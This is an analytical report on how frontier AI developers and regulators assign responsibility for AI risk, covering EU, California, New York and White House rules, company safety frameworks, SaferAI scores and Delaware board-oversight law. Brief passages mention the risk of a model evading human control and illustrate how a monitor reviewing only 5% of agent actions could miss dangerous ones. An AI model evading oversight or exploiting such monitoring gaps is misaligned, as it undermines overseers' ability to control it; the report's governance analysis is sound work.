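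The answer therefore probably depends on what the model is for. If the company intends to sell it in the EU, the duties should apply from training onwards. If the model stays inside the company but does work that a product depends on, such as screening users' requests for misuse, recital 97 gives the company little protection. The hardest case is a model that researchers use only for experiments, where the wording favours the company until an experiment harms somebody outside it. The facts can also be difficult to establish. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU.

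The Code's schedule also depends on a release. A company must, at a minimum, complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and the yearly review of its framework is timed from the same date. If the company never places the model on the market, only the lighter checks during development would clearly apply.

Whether Commitment 8 covers unreleased models is less uncertain than it first appears. Its roles belong to the company, and Measure 8.1 covers the systemic risks from "their models" without excluding unreleased ones. A developer with even one covered model on the EU market already needs a named owner, a monitor and a supervising committee. It would be strange if the head of research owned the risk from last year's product and nobody owned the risk from a stronger unreleased model. A company could perhaps defend that arrangement in court, but its board ought not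 to accept it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, expressly addresses internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

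Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest of the framework. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, how it reviews safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human control. The company also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

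The law does not require companies to create specific posts. A company could comply by accurately describing a committee of executives that approves releases, even if it had no independent monitor or internal audit. Directors have almost no role beyond receiving regular reports on concerns that staff raise through an anonymous channel. As written, the law is much weaker than Measure 8.1.

One strength of SB 53 is that it holds a company to the division of roles it publishes, though it leaves that division to the company. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that a chief risk officer will review each release, and the company releases a model without the review, it has broken the law. But a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less,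 so lawyers will often advise a vague framework. A penalty of $1 million is too small to make a company of this size write a better one.

New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same model. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, a small step towards a named owner. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. These brought the text close to California's, including a requirement that companies publish a framework covering their governance practices. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, whose officials have long experience of supervising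 banks and insurers, and so of scrutinising how companies assign responsibility.

The sponsors of these laws consider the matter unsettled. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026) called the summer's incidents alarming and "a warning shot to us all".

### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal statute, but President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. Most people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta signed the accord after refusing the Code.

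Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
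2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The accord's design resembles the three lines model. The board committee corresponds to oversight in the Code, the external auditor to assurance, and the internal team to something between monitoring and internal audit. The accord is stricter than the Code in two respects. It calls for an external auditor in every case, whereas the Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". It also calls for the board committee to be independent, so an American company could not use a committee run by its chief executive.

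The accord does not require an executive to own the risk and answer for it, as the head of research or product would under the Code. A company could carry out all four layers of the accord (controls, a team to check them, an auditor and a committee) without naming such a person. The accord also makes the internal team responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed, so the team that checks the controls can easily end up managing the repairs.

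The accord's phrase "operating as intended" has a more technical weakness. Auditors distinguish between whether a control works as designed and whether its design is adequate. Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to review 5% of what its agents do, and the software does exactly that. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if a dangerous action would usually fall in the other 95%. The Code asks for assurance about adequacy, which is harder to judge and is what a board needs to know. An auditor under the accord may also assess adequacy, but the quoted wording does not require it.

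Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments they made in the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump defended self-policing by arguing that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That argument seems inconsistent with the accord's third layer, in which outsiders examine the companies' controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies could reduce the risks. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

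For two months the commitments had no dates either. During that time, on 15 October, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force set up a working group on the accord and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. But its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents or a failure to take responsibility.

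On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
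| By 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The missing deadline matters because a board committee that meets on 31 January will review compliance with standards that may have come into force that day, and an auditor hired at the end of December will have had a month at most. The committee will probably have to rely on the internal team and on the executives whose work it is reviewing. The companies also only "will aim" to hold this meeting, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

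The same statement describes the companies hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors safety for a year will end up assessing arrangements they helped to run. The phrase may just be loose wording in a press statement, but a careful company would still specify in the auditor's contract whether the role includes monitoring.

State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company covered by SB 53 writes the board committee and the external auditor into its published framework, California can penalise it for failing to use them. The accord does not require companies to do this, so whether they do it in early 2027 will be a fair indication of how seriously they take their promise.

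The table sets the instruments against the four roles.

| Instrument | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No post named | The company as provider | No post named | No post named | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The Code, full list | Committee of the supervisory body, or another independent body | Executives who run research or products | An executive outside research and products | A named party with internal audit or an equivalent, and outside help as appropriate | Loss of the presumption; the company must justify its own arrangement |
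| The Code, smaller companies | One member of the supervisory body | As in the full list | At least one executive | Periodic review by the supervisory body | As in the full list |
| California's SB 53 | Directors receive reports of staff concerns | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | Framework describes the use of third parties | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework |
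| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework describes governance practices | Framework describes governance practices | Framework describes governance practices | Framework describes the use of third parties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Independent committee of the board | No post named | Internal team that checks the controls | External auditor or evaluator | No penalty |

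## How do the leading developers divide the roles on paper?

Both the Code and California's law rely heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. Signatories of the Code tell the AI Office who holds which role in their safety framework, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework. These documents vary widely in how much they reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic name the bodies involved in deciding whether to release a model, but Google DeepMind had named almost none of its own by late 2025.

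OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties in California and the EU, while the older Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most severe risks. Anthropic's main policy is voluntary, and it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. An outsider therefore has to read both of a company's documents to learn who does what. The AI Office may know more than the public documents contain, since OpenAI describes its public text as a summary of its full framework for the EU.

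### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Before a release at OpenAI, staff compile their test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the reports, assesses how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, and recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to release, under the supervision of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

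The Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, gives the committee its powers. Members can look into the company's processes, review decisions, and require reports and information from the leadership. If necessary, the board can "reverse a decision" or order the leadership to take a different course. These powers are substantial, because a committee that could only ask questions would depend on the goodwill of the executives it supervises.

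Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the committee has the final say over the release of new models. That is more power than the quoted wording grants. A power to reverse decisions helps only if the committee hears about a decision in time, and it can't undo harm done between the launch and the reversal. Requiring the committee's approval before every release would avoid these timing problems. OpenAI may well follow this stricter practice, but the wording doesn't require it.

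Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view is unlikely to approve everything the executives propose. Neither Kolter nor Christiano is an OpenAI executive, so the people in charge of oversight do not run research or products.

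The Safety Advisory Group's role is less secure, because OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". This exception may be justified, for example in an emergency that needs an answer within the hour, but the quoted wording does not limit it to emergencies, so an executive could also use it just to save time.

OpenAI also makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is its provider in the EU, responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". This formally fits the AI Act, which places its duties on the provider. But the directors of a subsidiary cannot normally overrule its parent company, which trains the models, though they could presumably refuse to put a model on the European market. The framework does not list their powers or explain how they would learn of a worrying test result. It does guarantee that they, like the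 Safety and Security Committee, receive a presentation of any material change to the framework itself.

Ownership is the vaguest of the four roles. Under the Code, particular executives should own the risk, typically the heads of research or product, so "leadership" is not specific enough. The Frontier Governance Framework lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department then determines which changes are necessary. A head of research could take part only as a member of the executive leadership. OpenAI also has a response plan for safety incidents and teams to carry it out, but the framework does not name the executive in charge.

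The people in OpenAI's safety posts changed in 2026. Saachi Jain is now head of safety, and the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Jain, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, when OpenAI moved safety back into research. The company disputes reports that it also disbanded its preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran preparedness, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW names no successor, so it is unclear whether anyone still holds the framework's post of "Head of Preparedness". If Jain's department is part of research, OpenAI would struggle to present Jain as the independent monitor that the Code's list describes.

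### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a single officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsibility for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it, and handles reports of violations. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July, as current on 2 December.

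Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks of the company's models and write a draft, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and comments, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then share the report, their decisions and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors.

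| Decision | Whose approval it needs | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report, with the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive it promptly afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | Internal experts write the draft |
| Relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model | Responsible Scaling Officer | The Trust gets regular briefings |
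| Change to the policy | Board | The chief executive and the officer propose it; the board consults the Trust |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Trust | Anthropic consults the board |
| Outside review at the Trust's request | None beyond the request | Anthropic must arrange it |

Marginal risk is the risk that a company's own models add to the risk already posed by everyone else's. A developer might argue that releasing a dangerous model does little harm because competitors sell similar ones. Anthropic is right to require extra approval when such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision, since every developer could make the same argument about the others. But the policy does not specify who determines whether the role is major, so the chief executive and the officer could avoid a vote by presenting the argument as a minor point. Anthropic's rules on redactions are better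 because the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Extending that rule to marginal risk would settle who decides.

Anthropic's board plays a small part in ordinary decisions. It learns about a Risk Report after the executives have approved it, and the reports follow a schedule rather than accompanying each model release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it launches a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy includes no step for the board to see this analysis before launch. OpenAI's committee has clearer powers to intervene.

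The Responsible Scaling Officer's role is also hard to classify because it involves both making decisions and checking them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from version 2.2 whether the post belonged to the first line or the second, and version 3.4 does not settle the question. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, but the current policy does not name the holder. If Kaplan still has the job, Anthropic appears to have a clear owner of the risk but no separate monitor. A chief scientist is a natural owner, but the independent monitor on the Code's list must be an executive who is not responsible for research.

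Anthropic has partly compensated for this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, though none of them has the job of objecting to it. Staff can report a breach of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also hears about all such reports every quarter. These rules help more when somebody suspects a breach than when everyone has followed the policy but the judgement was poor.

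The Trust, Anthropic's most distinctive body, would fit the Code's description of another suitable independent body well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The Trust holds a special class of stock through which it generally elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board that supervises the executives, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sits on it.

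*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October. The Trust had filled three of its four, common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. Directors do not necessarily vote in blocs, but on paper the Trust had lost its majority. The Trust would still have kept its separate vote on a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk.

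After the share sale, the founders will hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*). The Trust's independence from investors is fairly well protected, but its independence from the founders depends on how the employees would vote.

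### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's framework was more specific about risks than about responsibilities. In the sample that Stelling and colleagues studied, it was the only framework to cover all four of the risks that the Code names. On governance, it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without explaining which bodies these were or what they could decide. Under version 2.0, staff would update the argument for a model's safety through new tests and revised threat models, but under version 3.0 they may do so "if deemed necessary", and people outside Google cannot tell who decides whether it is.

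Google has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a proper description of its roles, regardless of what it publishes. Its public description may therefore reflect caution about disclosure more than how the company is organised internally.

Microsoft almost reverses this pattern. Its framework gives designated senior executives authority over risk, the clearest assignment of ownership in the sample, and connects AI risk to the company's existing governance, including independent internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors examine the safeguards themselves or only compliance with procedure. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose duties are vaguely defined. A large, old company can borrow much of its structure for managing AI risk from other parts of the business, but auditors who know financial controls may know little about testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

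Under Amazon's framework, testers report any result that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president comes close to the Code's idea of an owner, since that executive's own team built the model.

Meta's framework mentions a leadership team that makes decisions and outside experts consulted "where relevant", but no executive responsible for challenging the team. xAI's framework briefly covers who owns each risk. It commits the company to regular reviews of its compliance with the framework, but not to an independent audit, and describes no structured reporting of risks to senior management or the board.

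The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu had both promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework, but neither had done so when SaferAI chose its sample. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Mistral has since signed the Code, which requires a framework but allows the company to publish little of it.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had the most complete committee of executives. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. No head of research or product sits on it, so it could plausibly serve as a second line. Naver, a South Korean company, gives its board or the risk management committee the final decision on a model's risks. Neither company is usually counted among the leaders in AI capabilities, but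 their arrangements show that the gaps at larger companies are not due to a lack of good examples.

### The companies against the four roles

The table shows how each developer's published arrangements assign the four roles. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on their 2026 documents, and the other rows are based on the versions SaferAI evaluated in 2025. "Gap" means the published framework does not clearly assign the role to anyone.

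| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; OpenAI Ireland's board for the EU | Partial gap: "leadership" decides, with no particular executive named | Safety Advisory Group; head of safety, whose independence from research is doubtful | Gap in internal audit; outside audits of security and outside assessors |
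| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no risk committee named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Gap: the same officer, with no separate monitor | Internal review; yearly outside review of procedure; some outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Gap: unnamed "governance bodies" | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Microsoft | Gap: no board committee described for AI risk | Designated senior executives | Partial gap: Chief Responsible AI Officer, duties unclear | Internal audit, scope unclear |
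| Meta | Gap | Partial gap: a leadership team | Gap: experts consulted "where relevant" | Gap |
| xAI | Gap | Partial gap: few details | Gap | Gap: reviews without an independent auditor |
| Mistral | Gap: no framework published in 2025 | Gap | Gap | Gap |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four outside assessors, starting in November 2026.

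No company fills every column, though a gap in this table does not prove that nobody does the work. OpenAI has the stronger arrangement for oversight, and Anthropic is clearer about ownership. Both fail the Code's test of separation, OpenAI because it may have placed its monitor inside research, and Anthropic because it seems to have combined the monitor with the owner.

### SaferAI's scores

In its December 2025 evaluation, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

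One researcher scored the governance criteria first, another scored the other three dimensions, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

Audit and oversight each make up 20% of the governance score, and risk culture makes up 10%. Decision-making, advice and challenge, and transparency make up the other half. Governance is a quarter of the overall score, so oversight and audit are each worth at most 5 points out of 100. A company with neither could still score 90%. This weighting is defensible for a broad evaluation, but it makes the overall score a poor guide to whether a company has separated the four roles.

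| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal overall scores, but Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance. It scored 75% for both its Responsible Scaling Officer and the Trust, and 90% for protecting staff who speak up. OpenAI did better on its Safety Advisory Group and board committee, scoring 90% for each, but scored zero for internal audit, as did six other companies.

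SaferAI awarded the 75% for having an executive risk officer, in this case the Responsible Scaling Officer. The score reflects whether the company has given a named post clear duties, which is slightly different from the Code's test of separation. Under that test, the same post could score zero for monitoring and full marks for ownership.

G42's framework came third overall and second on governance, but a reader should probably give this score less weight than the others because SaferAI helped to write the framework. The researchers disclosed this, and an organisation that knows the criteria will naturally help to write a document that meets them.

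A company that adopted the best provision in the sample for each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. The median governance score was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist and companies have not adopted them, while good methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented. This explanation is plausible because banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The governance gaps are also harder to excuse, since a developer can appoint a head of audit without waiting for a scientific advance.

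### Other ratings and later changes

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also rated Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch and the Index include safety research and reports on individual models, while SaferAI counted only the commitments in each company's framework. A company with a strong research record and a vague policy will therefore do better on those two ratings than on SaferAI's. SaferAI's approach is better for judging accountability, but it provides less information about how safe the models are.

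Several of the scored documents are now out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has issued five versions since. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unilateral commitment. In a long public explanation, Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued could make the world more dangerous.

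The later versions may be slightly better on governance alone. Version 3.2, from April, gave the Trust a right to regular briefings, the power to demand an outside review and a veto over the choice of reviewers. Anthropic could now score higher on oversight but lower on its commitment to stop. A combined score would hide the weaker commitment to stop, which is probably the more important change.

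OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also appeared after the evaluation. Its provision for the Irish board adds an oversight body but would not obviously raise the scores for ownership or internal audit. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during SaferAI's evaluation, and the researchers scored them again. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced several uses of "would" with "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company explained its changes the way Anthropic did, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes reflected lessons learned or just a desire for more freedom.

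### What a score can show about practice

A high score shows that a company has made specific public promises, so staff, journalists and regulators can ask whether it kept them. When the score is low, outsiders have little to hold the company to. The scores don't measure whether the people in the posts do their work well.

Companies do not always keep the commitments in their frameworks. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although the company's framework had committed it to sharing the results. Anthropic (2026) reports smaller lapses in its version history. When it reviewed its policy's first year, it found that some evaluations had finished three days late and others had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing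 the lapses, but the episode also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

SaferAI can also score a developer too low. A developer with good internal checks may publish very little because its lawyers are cautious, and it would then score below a company with a detailed document and no intention of following it. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that their method cannot detect a badly designed process. For example, a company can earn points for appointing outside auditors even if it chooses incompetent ones.

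Another reason small differences in the scores mean little is that evaluators can reasonably disagree. If SaferAI's two criteria for oversight, the board's role and an additional body, count equally, each is worth 2.5 points of the overall score. If a second team of evaluators rated Anthropic's board 50% instead of 25%, Anthropic's total would rise by about 0.6 points. Two such disagreements are enough to create or remove a one-point lead, which is the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap between either of them and Cohere is too large for any reasonable disagreement to eliminate.

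A document can also stay the same while the organisation changes. OpenAI's 90% score for its Safety Advisory Group would not have changed when the company reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, because SaferAI scored the text, not the staff. Evidence of how the bodies use their powers would be more informative, such as how often OpenAI's board committee has delayed a release or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has refused one. When joining OpenAI's board, Christiano similarly wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

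## What does oversight by a board or similar body involve?

A company passes the Code's test for oversight by giving the task to a specific committee of its supervisory body or to one or more suitable independent bodies. At a smaller company, a single director may be "primarily" responsible for oversight, which presumably leaves the other directors with some responsibility.

The test covers who does the job but little of how they do it. Samwald and colleagues did not specify what the committee's members should know about AI, which reports they should receive, or whether they can stop a release. On a literal reading, a committee that knew nothing about AI and could only give advice might pass. Ordinary corporate practice, company law and the history of boards that failed give a better idea of what the work requires.

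### Supervising executives without doing their job

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that list a board's main functions. These include deciding which risks the company will accept and to what degree, overseeing the system for managing risk, and replacing senior executives when necessary. Running the business is the executives' job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made the same distinction in May 2026 as a paid expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board doesn't manage the organisation but oversees its officers and employees to make sure they fulfil its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

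Oversight at a frontier AI developer starts with the safety framework. Under the Code, a framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the board is not guaranteed a vote. Directors should insist on one, because the framework defines the company's risk tiers. They should also read the company's yearly assessment of the framework, which is one of the few documents that require executives to disclose their own lapses. It has to cover any cases where staff did not follow the framework, and why.

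The board should set the acceptable level of risk partly because executives who decide on one launch at a time may not notice how small risks add up. Suppose that a company accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each release and makes 12 releases a year for five years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%

An executive could defend each of the 60 decisions, and the board might still find the total unacceptable. Nobody can measure such probabilities this precisely, so a real board would have to define its limit using things the company can test, such as how much a model helps an untrained person with a dangerous task. The board can still ask executives how many releases near that limit they are planning.

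The committee needs regular reports and a rule about which events executives must report at once. These should include a serious incident, a model that reaches a new risk tier, and a dispute between the head of research and the chief risk officer over a launch. Without such a rule, if the committee meets every three months, a warning that comes up on a random day will wait about six and a half weeks on average. The Code asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and the committee can plan its meetings around that estimate.

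Directors will learn more by asking which test result would have stopped the launch, and who on the staff disagreed with the decision, than by asking whether the model is safe. The last question reveals little because the executives would not have proposed the launch if they thought the model was unsafe. If the head of research cannot name a result that would have stopped the launch, the company was probably going to release the model whatever the tests found.

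Some committees can also delay or stop a release. This is still oversight if the directors refuse, give their reasons, and leave the executives to decide how to fix the problem. Requiring the committee's approval for every release keeps the directors informed, but after approving thirty launches they will be reluctant to conclude that the company's judgement was poor all along. It is probably best to require approval only for models that reach a new tier and for launches on which the executives disagree.

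### Risk committee, audit committee or outside body

The Code treats these designs as equally acceptable, but they have different weaknesses.

| | Risk committee | Audit committee | Outside trust or council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if no executive sits on it | Usually strong, since American stock exchanges require independent members | Potentially the strongest, depending on who chooses the members |
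| Expertise | The company can recruit directors who know AI | Mostly accounting and finance | The company can choose members who know AI |
| Information | Reports from the risk officer and the owners of the risk | Direct contact with internal and external auditors | Only what its founding documents entitle it to |
| Power to enforce | Whatever the board delegates to it | Whatever the board delegates to it | Anything from electing directors to giving advice |

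The OECD notes that some companies have set up a risk committee, while others have expanded the role of the audit committee. Expanding the audit committee's role is easier, but its members then have to divide their time between AI risk and the accounts. A frontier AI developer should probably have a separate risk committee, with one member who also sits on the audit committee and can pass on the auditors' findings. Under the OECD's principles, the full board keeps final responsibility, so the other directors cannot leave the subject to the risk committee.

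An outside body works better as a backstop than as the main overseer. A trust that elects directors, like Anthropic's, has significant power over the company, but replacing a director takes much longer than launching a model. An advisory council's influence depends on whether executives are willing to listen.

People disagree about how much directors need to know about AI. OpenAI's lawyer tried to discredit Schizer for knowing nothing about the technology, and Schizer replied that judging a nonprofit board's responsibilities did not require technical knowledge. That is a fair answer if the question is whether executives kept the board informed. But a director who has never read a model evaluation is unlikely to notice when one leaves out an important test. At least one or two members should be able to read the tests themselves, and the committee should have its own budget for outside advice.

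### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have developed the best-known American law on directors' duty of oversight. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees illegally paid doctors for referring patients. This cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, approved a settlement, and its chancellor wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them.

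Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. Both require bad faith, so directors who make an honest effort but do it badly are normally not liable. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

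Shareholders therefore rarely win these cases. The OECD supports protecting directors who decide diligently and in good faith, because it lets them make decisions that might fail. Such protection makes sense for ordinary business risks, which shareholders can spread by owning many companies, but less sense for systemic risk, because much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares and had no say in the decision.

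Claims about product safety have done better in recent years. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to proceed after contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The company made only ice cream, yet its board had no committee on food safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing decision in the same series of cases, in which independent directors faced possible personal liability for failing to oversee a company's core risks.

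### Boeing's board and airplane safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors over the company's losses, and the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their main claim to go ahead in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true, but many of these came from Boeing's board documents.

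According to the decision, no committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required management to report safety problems to it. Directors received reports when executives chose to send them, and these mostly contained favourable or strategic information. Managers had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX that never reached the board.

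The claim also covered the months between the crashes. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, the judge, accepted that the first crash was a red flag and that the directors had treated it mainly as a public relations problem. After the second crash, the board's lead director told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first and had considered grounding the planes, but the documents contradicted this. Zurn inferred from such statements that the directors knew what they should have been doing, which helped the shareholders argue bad faith.

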